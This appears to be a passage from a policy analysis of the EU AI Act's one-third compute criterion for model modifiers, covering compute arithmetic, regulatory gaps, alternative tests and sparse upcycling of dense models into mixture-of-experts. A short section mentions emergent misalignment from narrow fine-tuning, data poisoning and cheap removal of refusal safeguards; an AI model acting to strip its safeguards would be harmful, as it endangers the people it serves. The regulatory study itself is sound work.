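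A fixed threshold would treat large and small models differently. Training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one on the same text, so a company could cross a fixed line merely because the model it started from was large. The Commission wants equal treatment regardless of parameter count. For a dense model with P parameters, trained on D_original tokens and then modified with D_new tokens, the parameters cancel out:

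share = (6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

At least for ordinary continued training, the one-third rule therefore makes a modifier a provider once it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

The Commission's argument refers to the number of parameters without distinguishing active from total. For an MoE model, the compute for a modification grows with the active parameters, but these cancel out of the ratio to the original compute in the same way. A modifier of the 32-billion-active model reaches a third at 5 trillion tokens, the same as for a dense model of 32 billion parameters trained on the same data. The ratio is wrong if the two compute figures use different parameter counts. If the original developer had mistakenly reported 9×10^25 FLOP by counting all trillion parameters, and the modifier correctly counted only the active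 ones, the modifier could train on about 156 trillion tokens before it appeared to reach a third.

The cancellation also fails if the modification changes how many parameters are active. The share is then:

share = (A_new / A_original) × (D_new / D_original)

Here A is the number of active parameters. Suppose a third party takes a dense model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and turns it into an MoE model with 16 billion active parameters. It reaches a third of the original training compute after about 3.1 trillion tokens, instead of the 5 trillion it would need if it kept the model dense. Freezing most of the weights raises the number of tokens needed, because a frozen parameter takes about four operations per token instead of six. A company that trains only a small add-on to the otherwise frozen dense model reaches a third at about 7.5 trillion tokens.

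The rule doesn't quite ensure equal treatment even for dense models, because developers train models of different sizes on very different amounts of data. For example, the Commission's reference Model C has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, while its Model F has 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. If a company trained each on another 5 trillion tokens, it would use compute equal to 14% of the original for Model C and 42% for Model F, so it would become a provider only for Model F.

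The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

### Crossing 10^25 FLOP with a small modification

The one-third criterion compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model, while the systemic-risk threshold applies to the sum of the two. A modification can therefore fall below one third of the original's compute and still bring the total above the systemic-risk threshold.

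| Original (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Share | Total (FLOP) | New provider under the criterion? | Modifier's duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 5×10^23 | 50% | 1.5×10^24 | Yes | Ordinary, for the modification only |
| 9×10^24 | 2×10^24 | 22% | 1.1×10^25 | No | Unsettled |
| 8×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 37.5% | 1.1×10^25 | Yes | Systemic-risk duties and notification |
| 5×10^25 | 10^25 | 20% | 6×10^25 | No | None as a provider |
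| 5×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 40% | 7×10^25 | Yes | Systemic-risk duties and notification |

(The last two rows assume that the original is classified as a model with systemic risk.)

In the second row, the inherited compute takes the modified model past 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But the modifier used only 22% of the original compute, so under the criterion it isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify. The original developer's model is still at 9×10^24 FLOP, because training by an unrelated company isn't part of that model's lifecycle. The modified model is therefore above the threshold, but no provider is obviously responsible for it.

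Under the April 2025 draft, as artificialintelligenceact.eu describes it, a modifier would have become a provider if the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold but the original and the modification together exceeded it. The final guidelines omit this rule. The Commission may have dropped it deliberately. That would fit its aim of sparing most modifiers, and 22% more compute will rarely transform a model. But the 10^25 threshold is in the Act, which outranks the guidelines. One could also argue that moving a model into the systemic-risk class is a significant change in systemic risk, whatever the modification's share of compute. If the Commission agreed, the modifier would have to meet the full set of duties.

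The first reading is closer to the text of the guidelines, but it leaves a gap that a developer could exploit. A company could stop training just short of 10^25 FLOP and release the weights, and a second company could add almost a third more. The resulting model would have a cumulative training compute of about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, but no provider would have systemic-risk duties for it. The guidelines would close this gap only if the second company were acting on the first one's behalf. A modifier in this position should consult the AI Office before release.

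The third row has the same total, but the answer is clearer. The modification takes 37.5% of the original compute, so the modifier becomes a provider, and its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines' section on modified systemic-risk models applies only if the original was already classified as one, and this original was not. The modifier must still notify, because its own model meets the general threshold. It will normally know from its training plan that the model will meet the threshold, and must then notify without delay and within two weeks at most, even if the run is still months away.

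In the fourth row, the modifier uses 10^25 FLOP, equal to the systemic-risk threshold, yet doesn't become a provider under the criterion. If the modifier could neither learn nor estimate the original model's compute, the substitute threshold of 3.3×10^24 FLOP would apply, and the same modification would make it a provider.

### Several modifiers in a row

Several parties often modify an open model in turn. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6×10^24 FLOP, and three unrelated companies then modify it, each using 20% of that amount. Together they add 60%, bringing the total to 9.6×10^24 FLOP, but each company stays well below one-third. If each company instead uses 20% of the total compute behind the version it received, the final total is 1.04×10^25 FLOP. The third company's model then exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, although none of the three companies has met the one-third criterion.

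The guidelines compare "the modification" with "the original model", which most naturally means that each company counts only its own training. They don't require a company to include training that others did earlier. The significant-change standard might still apply to the third company if its version differed greatly from the original release, though the other two companies could be responsible for most of that difference.

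A single company that makes three modifications of 20% has a weaker case for counting them separately. Orrick notes that the guidelines leave this open too, and advises modifiers to keep a running total because the Commission emphasizes the whole lifecycle and cumulative compute. This is sound advice, since any company could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting a long run into short ones.

The one-third rule is harder to apply once an earlier modifier has become a provider, because the baseline is unclear. Suppose the original model took 5×10^24 FLOP to train and the first modifier added 2×10^24, or 40%, which made it the provider of a new model. A second modifier then adds 7.5×10^23. That is 11% of all the training compute behind the new model but 37.5% of the first modifier's own run, so the second modifier would become a provider only if that run alone were the baseline. Using all the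 compute makes more sense, because the criterion is meant to detect a significant change to the whole model. But the guidelines mention inherited weights only in connection with cumulative compute, so they leave the baseline unsettled for models without systemic risk.

The Commission has not published an answer to any of these cases. Its AI Act FAQ, as available in April 2026, repeats the one-third criterion and the two substitutes but does not cover successive modifiers or a small modification that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP.

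### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, also reports that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers.

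Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and risk mitigation, and more than 30 companies about copyright. She did not name them. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but both companies are original developers.

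As of early December 2026, no public report identifies a downstream modifier that has notified the Commission or received a request for information. The copyright requests are the most likely to have reached one, because they went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A modifier that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute must publish such a summary for the data it added. Outsiders can easily see when a summary is missing, but it is much harder to tell whether a company exceeded the one-third threshold, since the Commission may have to get one compute figure from the modifier and the other from the original developer.

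## The origin of the one-third figure and the tests proposed instead

The European Commission has not published a derivation of the one-third figure. The fraction first appeared in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, an April 2025 working paper open for comment until 22 May. At that stage the figure was one third of the legal threshold, rather than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

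### The April 2025 draft

The draft set fixed compute thresholds for modifications. The AI Office would have presumed that anyone who modified a general-purpose model using more than about 3×10^21 FLOP was a provider. That is a third of 10^22 FLOP, the draft's proposed threshold for a general-purpose model. For original models with systemic risk, the amount was about 3×10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25.

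Some later accounts get this wrong. Orrick reports that the modifier threshold stayed the same in the final text, and Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes the draft as using a third of the original model's compute. The AI Office's phrase, "a third of the training compute threshold for the original model", is easy to misread, but the FLOP figures next to it show that it means a third of the threshold.

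Under the draft, a modifier of the earlier MoE model (32 billion active parameters, 15 trillion training tokens) would have become a provider after training it on about 16 billion tokens. The final guidelines raise that threshold to 5 trillion tokens, roughly 300 times as many.

The reasoning barely changed, though. In April the AI Office wrote that a model modified with more than the fixed amount "can be expected to display a significant change in properties and behaviour". In July the European Commission (2025) justified the relative threshold with the same expectation. Neither text cites an experiment or a scaling law. The same expectation was used to justify two amounts that differ 300-fold for one model, so it probably wasn't calculated from data.

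California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, may be a precedent. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3×10^25 operations. The AI Office's draft uses about the same ratio, also tied to a legal threshold, but does not mention the bill, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The draft was clearer about sparse models than the final guidelines. It defined P in the 6PD formula as the parameters active in each forward pass, and it named mixture-of-experts as one way of combining smaller models whose training compute must count towards the cumulative total.

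### From the consultation to the final text

Several respondents objected to relying on compute. BSA (2025), a software trade association, asked for a more flexible, risk-based approach and proportionate rules for downstream providers. It also warned that a rigid threshold could misidentify which companies the law covers. AFME, a European association of financial firms, opposed compute as the sole test of whether a model is general-purpose, but accepted 10^22 FLOP as sufficient for the time being (*Consultation Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general purpose AI*). FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, questioned whether companies could calculate compute in practice, since the necessary figures are often unavailable (*GPAI Consultation*).

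These are mainly complaints about the measure, and they don't explain why the Commission kept the fraction but changed what it was a fraction of. The guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't link any of the changes to a particular response.

| Point | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original without systemic risk | About 3×10^21 FLOP | A third of the original's compute |
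| Original with systemic risk | About 3×10^24 FLOP | A third of the original's compute |
| Original's compute unknown and impossible to estimate | Same fixed amounts | 3.3×10^22 or 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Modification takes the total past 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties, if the modifier could be expected to know the original's compute | No specific rule |
| Developer's own later training | A distinct model above the fixed amounts | Always the same model |
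| Effect of passing the threshold | Presumption | Indicative criterion |

The fourth row matters most for models just below 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office explained in April that it wanted to add the two amounts together because otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model for systemic risks. The original provider would not have assessed them, because its model was not in the systemic-risk class. The guidelines contain no response to this argument.

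### A threshold of 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose a lower figure in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* and show how they reached it. They were answering a slightly different question, namely when fine-tuning should count towards the 10^26-operation reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. They were concerned that a developer could stop training just below the threshold, then resume on general-purpose data and call it fine-tuning.

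They didn't want to count all fine-tuning. It typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. So they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would detectably improve a model's general capabilities.

Their measure is test loss, the model's average error when it predicts text it was not trained on. The derivation uses data from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how loss falls with model size and training data:

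1. The standard deviation of the loss is around 1%, so an improvement has to be about 2% to be detectable with 95% confidence.
2. Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15.
3. The compute needed for a 2% improvement is therefore 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original, an increase of 14.4%.
4. They round this up to 15% to avoid false positives.

By the same formula, a third more compute reduces loss by about 4.2%. On this reasoning, the Commission's threshold requires about twice the smallest detectable improvement.

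The second step is doubtful because Pistillo and Villalobos apply an exponent of about 0.15 to the whole loss, when it describes only part of it. The Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues, splits the loss into a constant that no amount of training removes and a remainder that shrinks with more parameters and more data. The exponent describes how the remainder falls when a developer increases both in the best proportion. For the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the constant is 1.69 out of a predicted loss of about 1.94, so most of the loss can't shrink.

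A modifier also usually keeps the model the same size and adds only data. Under the published formula, 15% more data would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.3%, and 33% more would lower it by about 0.65%. Lowering it by 2% would take about 2.6 times the original data in total. If 2% is the right target, the correct calculation would therefore put the threshold well above a third.

But 2% may be too demanding. If the 1% standard deviation reflects differences between separately trained models, it is a poor guide to how precisely one can compare a single model before and after a modification. Much smaller changes might be detectable when both versions are tested on the same text. A detectable change also need not be legally significant, and a large change on one task can occur without a detectable change in average loss.

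The scaling law describes what happens when a developer trains on more text of the same general kind, so applying it to fine-tuning assumes that fine-tuning data behaves like pre-training data. A model fine-tuned on medical records or chat transcripts may improve a great deal on its intended task while its loss on general text stays flat or gets worse. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate this with three families of models, all fine-tuned with less than 10% of the original compute. They conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. In a footnote they also cite UL2R, a method that changes the training objective, which drastically improved results on various tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

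The 15% figure is best suited to the loophole it was meant to close, where a developer continues general training under another name. It would also apply to the total of several instalments of training, a point the Commission leaves open. In the previous section's example, a modifier adds 2×10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9×10^24. That is 22%, so a 15% threshold would make the modifier a provider. Some of the gap would remain, because someone could still add 10% to a model trained with 9.5×10^24 FLOP and take it to about 1.05×10^25 without becoming a provider.

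Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their threshold would spare small organisations, because 15% of a 10^26 FLOP training run costs over $15 million. This is less reassuring for ordinary models under the EU rules. At the same price per operation, 15% of a 10^23 FLOP run costs about $15,000, and a third costs about $33,000. (The same paper also estimates how much compute developers save by enlarging an existing model, which bears on the conversion of dense models into MoE models.)

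### Measuring the change in behaviour

One could test a model before and after it is modified, instead of estimating how much a given amount of compute changes it. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explore this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They think there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one, but that the change in its behaviour is relevant to deciding whether to treat it as new.

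One of their direct measures compares capability profiles. An evaluator tests both models on questions of graded difficulty and gives each model a level in four broad cognitive domains. The difference between the profiles is the sum of the absolute differences in each domain:

d = |C_original,1 − C_modified,1| + … + |C_original,4 − C_modified,4|

If the original's levels are 4, 3, 3 and 2 and the modified model's are 4, 4, 3 and 1, the distance is the sum of the differences, which is 2. An alternative is to use only the largest single difference, which here is 1. The paper favors the sum because successive changes add up as long as they don't reverse each other. When several companies modify a model in turn, this would make it possible to see how much each contributed to the total change.

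The other direct measure compares answers to individual questions. Its score, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), uses the probabilities that two models assign to each option in a multiple-choice test:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. Suppose both models give the correct answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.85, κ is about 0.57. A κ of 1 means the models always choose the same option with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

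The two measures can give different results. A modified model might get different questions right than the original did, but the same number at each level of difficulty, which changes κ but not the profile. Or it might answer every easy question as before but also solve much harder ones, which changes the profile a lot and κ only a little. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do, and because κ depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

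They acknowledge a drawback to this preference, which is that a model's capabilities may stay the same while its propensities, or what it tends to do with those capabilities, change. If a modifier trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the model's capability profile could look almost identical. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave that for future work.

Testing every modified model takes effort, so the study's second approach uses proxies such as the monetary cost and compute of the modification, the amount and variety of data, and measures of how strongly the method alters the weights. The Commission's criterion is one such proxy. According to the study, none of these proxies can probably be linked to behaviour without experiments, because methods differ in how much they change a model for a given amount of compute, and removing a skill is much easier than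 adding one. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, can change behaviour even though the study treats compute as inapplicable to it.

In the proposed experiments, researchers would apply one method at a time to several models in varying strengths, measure the change in capability profiles, and check whether the proxy predicts that change. They would derive a threshold for the proxy from a threshold for behaviour only if it does. The proposal gives the example of compressing GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and testing each version.

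They report no results from such experiments and set no threshold for either approach, because they consider the threshold a policy choice. On the effort required, they say only that assessing a modification may be "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find reliable proxies. A behavioural test therefore isn't ready to replace the one-third criterion. It would have a clear advantage for merged models, however, because merging can produce a new model with almost no training compute, and a behavioural test could still measure any change in behaviour.

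### Small modifications with large effects

The strongest evidence against relying on compute comes from modifications far below either 15% or a third. Experiments since early 2025 have shown that fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset, such as examples of insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Hacker and Holweg cite this work to argue that even a small modification can be harmful. They also point to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a few malicious examples in the training data.

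The MoE model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning it on 10 million more would use less than a millionth of the original training compute. Lowering the threshold from a third to 15% would still exclude this case, and a threshold low enough to include it would also include practically every fine-tuned model on the internet.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) extends the objection to methods that need hardly any training. Its examples are knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals while it runs. The paper classifies 48 techniques by mechanism, goal, data requirements, persistence, scope and model type, but not by compute. The taxonomy gives a modifier a better vocabulary for documenting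 a change, but the paper doesn't propose a replacement threshold, and it treats the legal classification of any particular change as a separate question.

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong, based on a method that engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and detectability. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the compute threshold or if the review found major risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. They accept that a third is high, but consider it justifiable if the review always accompanies it.

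This is an improvement for risks that a modifier can foresee. Emergent misalignment is harder to foresee because the harmful behaviour appears in areas unrelated to the training data, so a company reviewing an apparently innocuous dataset might find nothing. It would have to test the finished model as well. The review would also bring back the uncertainty that a numerical threshold avoids, since two companies could reasonably disagree about what counts as a major risk.

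*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, deals mostly with high-risk AI systems, for which the Act has a separate concept of substantial modification. It does not discuss the one-third criterion or compute as a trigger. Schnurr would allow quantitative thresholds as support for broader criteria, provided they don't favour one technology over another. He also describes the Blue Guide on EU product law, whose full test for a modified product is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased, neither of which can be determined from a compute figure.

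Schnurr also suggests a periodic review of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, though he warns that this would mean extra work for companies. A similar review of general-purpose models could address the case where several modifiers each add 20%. Someone would have to keep track of the whole chain, which is difficult when the companies have no contracts with one another.

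The case for a simple, high number is mainly practical, because a company can calculate its share before training and the Commission can check it afterwards. The AI Office argued in its April draft that benchmarks were still too immature to decide which models are general-purpose, and that compute was an imperfect proxy but the best available for legal certainty. A high threshold also protects the many businesses that only adapt existing models. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with the full set of obligations.

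The European Commission has a partial answer to the objection about small but risky changes. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so a modification that uses very little compute could still count as significant. The criterion is also meant to be forward-looking, and the Commission says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. This leaves the Commission room to act against an obviously dangerous modification, but it gives an ordinary company little help in deciding whether its own small modification counts as significant, because the guidelines offer no other measure.

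The Commission reasons that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't be expected to foresee the effects of large modifications. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones and cover them in its own risk assessment. For a powerful model with open weights, that assessment would include the possibility that someone cheaply removes the model's safeguards.

This answer works only if the original model's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP or the Commission has designated it as a systemic-risk model. Providers of other models have no duty to assess systemic risks, so there is no earlier assessment that could cover a small modification.

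## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Sparse upcycling turns a finished dense model into an MoE model with little additional compute. In 2024, researchers turned Llama 3 8B, Meta's open-weight dense model, into a model more than four times its size, using about 1% of the compute spent training the original. Almost all the cumulative training compute of such a model comes from the dense model. How well that total predicts what the model can do depends on how much of the training happened before the conversion and how much after.

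### The algorithm

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced the method:

1. Take a dense checkpoint and choose which layers to convert. (They usually converted half.)
2. In each chosen layer, copy the feed-forward network N times. The copies become the experts.
3. Keep everything else, including the attention layers and the remaining feed-forward networks.
4. Add a router with random weights to each converted layer, and continue training.

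A random router might seem likely to ruin the model's predictions. But the experts in a layer start out identical, so it doesn't matter which ones the router picks. Suppose it picks two for a token and gives them weights g1 and g2, which add up to 1. If F is the original network and x is its input, the layer's output is:

g1 × F(x) + g2 × F(x) = F(x)

The MoE model therefore begins with the same predictions as the dense one.

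This works only if the router first picks the two experts and then scales their routing weights to add up to 1. If it spreads the routing weights over all the experts first and then drops all but two, the output shrinks. *Llama 3 Meets MoE* (Vavre, He and colleagues, 2024) found that picking first gave a lower starting loss and faster training. NVIDIA's *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) reported consistently better results from the other order, but its researchers also enlarged the expert weights to make up for the shrinkage.

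Many recent MoE models use a large number of small experts, which makes the copying harder. He et al. cut each feed-forward network into pieces and copy the pieces. The new layer initially computes what the dense one did only if the router selects exactly one copy of every piece, so they give each complete set of pieces the same initial router weights. NVIDIA has since built the technique into its training library, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), so upcycling no longer takes much special engineering.

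### Why identical experts diverge

If two identical experts processed the same tokens with the same gating weights, they would receive the same updates and stay identical. The router prevents this by sending them different tokens. Their updates then differ slightly, the router learns which expert does better on which tokens, and the differences grow.

Upcycling works only if every expert gets some tokens. Developers usually add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss so that the router doesn't send most tokens to a few experts. When He and colleagues left out this penalty, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the loss plateaued early.

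The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also matters a great deal. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training. He et al. upcycled a 2-billion-parameter model and measured the cosine similarity between the experts and the original network, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction. When they kept the low final learning rate, the similarity stayed close to 1, so the experts were in effect eight or so copies of the same weights. When they raised the rate back to pre-training levels, the similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the model eventually reached a lower loss.

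Some developers also alter the copies before training. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) proposes resetting part of each expert to random values, and *Marco-MoE* (2026) adopts this on the grounds that plain copying discourages experts from specialising. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, saw no advantage from noise or partial changes in preliminary tests and copied the weights unchanged. These choices barely affect the compute count, since resetting weights takes almost no computation.

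### The compute behind an upcycled Llama 3

Vavre and colleagues converted some of Llama 3 8B's feed-forward layers into eight experts each, with two active per token, and trained the model on another 100 billion tokens.

| | Llama 3 8B | Upcycled model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 8 billion | 34.4 billion |
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 11.8 billion |
| Training tokens in this stage | 15 trillion | 100 billion |
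| Compute in this stage | 7.2×10^23 FLOP | 7.1×10^21 FLOP |
| Cumulative training compute | 7.2×10^23 FLOP | 7.3×10^23 FLOP |

One set of the converted feed-forward layers holds about 3.8 billion parameters. The MoE model has eight copies of this set where the dense model has one, which adds about 26.4 billion parameters. Each token passes through two experts instead of one network, so the number of active parameters rises by only one set, or about 3.8 billion.

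The dense stage takes 6 × 8×10^9 × 15×10^12 = 7.2×10^23 FLOP. The second stage takes 6 × 11.8×10^9 × 10^11, or about 7.1×10^21 FLOP, which is 0.98% of the first. The total includes the dense run only once, although all eight experts start from its weights.

Each stage needs its own active parameter count. Applying the finished model's 11.8 billion active parameters to all 15.1 trillion tokens gives 1.07×10^24 FLOP, which is 47% too high and well outside the European Commission's 30% margin. Using total parameters instead gives 3.1×10^24 FLOP, more than four times the correct figure.

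A hardware-based estimate of the second stage's compute is about 1.5×10^22 FLOP, twice the figure from parameters and tokens. It uses the 11,000 H100 GPU-hours and utilisation of about 39% that Vavre and colleagues report. They measured utilisation on 128 chips but trained on 512, so utilisation during training may have been lower, which would explain at least part of the gap. Even the higher estimate is only 2.1% of the original training compute, so the legal result is the same.

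If Meta had done the upcycling itself, the Commission's lifecycle rule would treat the result as the same model, even with four times as many parameters. The model's training compute was already above the 10^23 FLOP criterion before upcycling, and it is still far below 10^25 FLOP.

If an unrelated company did the upcycling, the cumulative total would be the same, but the one-third rule would decide whether the company became a provider. It would not become one, because the upcycling used only 1% or 2% of the original compute. To reach a third, it would need about 2.4×10^23 FLOP, which means training the MoE model on 3.4 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion. Even if the company couldn't find out or estimate Llama 3's compute, it would stay below the substitute threshold of 3.3×10^22 FLOP. The Commission's April 2025 draft set a fixed threshold of about 3×10^21 FLOP, under which the same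 company would have been presumed a provider.

The criterion is only indicative, so one could still argue that quadrupling a model's parameters is a significant change, but one would need evidence that the model became much more capable.

### Gains over further dense training

The evidence that upcycling improved Llama 3 is thin. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 62.1% to 64.1% with no worked examples in the prompt, but fell from 65.2% to 64.0% with five. Vavre and colleagues report eight results in all, and the average rose by 1.2 points.

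The training data could account for some of this. The mixture was 7 parts web text to 3 parts academic benchmark datasets, and the academic part held only 2.7 billion tokens. If the ratio refers to tokens, the model saw that part about 11 times. A fairer comparison is with the dense model trained further on the same mixture. After 27 billion tokens, the dense model scored 62.9% on MMLU without examples, and the MoE versions scored between 63.3% and 63.9%. With five examples, the dense model scored 62.4% and the MoE versions between 63.3% and 64.0%. So the conversion itself added roughly one point, and the MoE versions used about 1.5 times as much compute per token. It would be hard to call this a significant change in capabilities.

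He et al. found a larger gain in a much longer run. They started from Nemotron-4 15B, which NVIDIA had trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained the dense model and an upcycled version on another trillion tokens each. The dense model reached 65.3% on MMLU and the upcycled one 67.6%. The gain therefore didn't come from the extra data alone, but the comparison doesn't quite isolate the benefit of sparsity, because the two models may have used different amounts of compute. An MoE model that activates two full-size experts, for example, uses more compute per token than the dense model it came from.

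The second stage here used an eighth as many tokens as the first. An outside company that repeated the experiment would use less than a third of the original compute unless the conversion multiplied the number of active parameters by more than about 2.7.

The original experiments also favoured upcycling, though with older kinds of models. Komatsuzaki and colleagues used T5, which reads text and writes text in response, and Vision Transformers, which classify images. To raise one image model's score on a standard test by a percentage point, they had to train the dense version for another 58% of the original training time, but the upcycled version for only another 13%. Two upcycled T5 models beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, after 46% and 55% extra training. With little extra training, the upcycled and dense models performed about the same.

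Those results fall on both sides of the one-third threshold. If training time is a fair guide to compute, an outside company would have become a provider under the criterion by making either of the T5 models, but not by making the image model.

### Comparison with training from scratch

A developer with a finished dense model wants to know whether upcycling works better than training that model for longer. A regulator who relies on cumulative compute needs to compare the upcycled model with an MoE model trained from scratch instead. If cumulative compute is a good guide to capability, an upcycled model and a from-scratch model with the same cumulative compute should perform about equally well.

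*Skywork-MoE* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls the two ways of counting training compute "sunk cost" and "cumulative cost". The first leaves out the compute used to train the dense model because that training has already been done. The second includes it, as the EU's 10^25 threshold does.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a language MoE model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after about 120% of the dense model's training budget. At that point the upcycled model had used the same 120%, plus the 100% behind the dense checkpoint. Two models of equal quality thus had totals of 220% and 120%, and the sum overstated the upcycled one by more than 80%. (These figures are for training time on Google's chips rather than FLOP.)

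The experiments by Wei and colleagues are even less favourable to the sum. The team trained a 0.3-billion-parameter dense model on 300 billion tokens and saved checkpoints after 100 billion and 300 billion. They then made MoE models with eight experts, two of them active, starting from either one of these checkpoints or random weights. The MoE models had about 1.7 times as many active parameters as the dense model.

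With 100 billion tokens of MoE training, the from-scratch model roughly matched the one upcycled from the earlier checkpoint, and both beat the one upcycled from the later checkpoint. With 300 billion tokens, the from-scratch model beat all the upcycled ones. It also used less total compute, about 1.7 times that of the full dense run, compared with about 2.7 times for the model upcycled from the final checkpoint.

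Tuning may explain part of this. The upcycled models used lower learning rates than the from-scratch model, and the one with the lowest rate did worst in both comparisons. Its experts were also the most similar to one another in the longer training run. Wei and colleagues recommend training from scratch if the MoE's training budget is at least twice the dense model's, and upcycling if it is much smaller. They still upcycled their own large model, which has 146 billion total and 22 billion active parameters, from a 13-billion-parameter dense model they already had.

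### The interaction term

Liew and colleagues measured how the two stages combine. They trained dense models of up to 1 billion parameters for different lengths of time, upcycled them, and varied the length of the second stage too. The results fit this formula:

L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E

L is the test loss, D1 is the number of tokens in the dense stage, and D2 is the number after upcycling. E is the loss that no amount of training removes. A and the three αs are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

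The interaction term, α3 log D1, means that the longer the dense stage, the smaller the percentage by which doubling the second stage reduces the removable part of the loss. Without this term, the percentage would always be the same. More dense training therefore gives the MoE model a better start but slows its later progress. Liew and colleagues suggest that the experts of a heavily trained model are already close to good weights, which makes it harder for them to specialise. They offer this as intuition and say the term still lacks a theoretical explanation.

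The formula's interaction term can also be grouped with D1, which shows that each doubling of dense training helps less as the second stage gets longer. This is a difficulty for a rule that counts the compute from both stages in full.

For a version of the law that also includes model size, Liew and colleagues report α1 = 0.043, α2 = 0.085 and α3 = 0.0008. With these values, starting from a dense model with 1 billion parameters and using 20 billion tokens in each stage, doubling the tokens in the dense stage lowers the part of the loss that depends on data by about 1.7%, while doubling them in the MoE stage lowers it by about 4.5%. Each MoE token takes 1.75 times as much compute, but the reduction is 2.7 times as large, so each additional FLOP lowers this part of the loss about 1.5 times as much in the MoE stage as in the dense stage.

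Liew and colleagues also calculate when an MoE model trained from scratch catches up with an upcycled one. For an eight-expert MoE model based on a 1-billion-parameter dense model, training from scratch on 4 billion tokens reaches the same loss as training the dense model on 4 billion tokens and the upcycled model on 4 billion more. The upcycling route uses 57% more compute in total. Larger models reach this break-even point sooner. Liew and colleagues also find that a developer without an existing dense model does better to use the whole compute budget on a single dense or MoE run than to split it between the two stages.

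These numbers do not apply to commercial models, because the law predicts poorly at that scale. For Llama 3 8B, the fitted formulas predict a loss of about 1.78 for the upcycled model and about 1.65 for the original dense model. This would mean that upcycling made the model clearly worse, but its benchmark scores rose slightly. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

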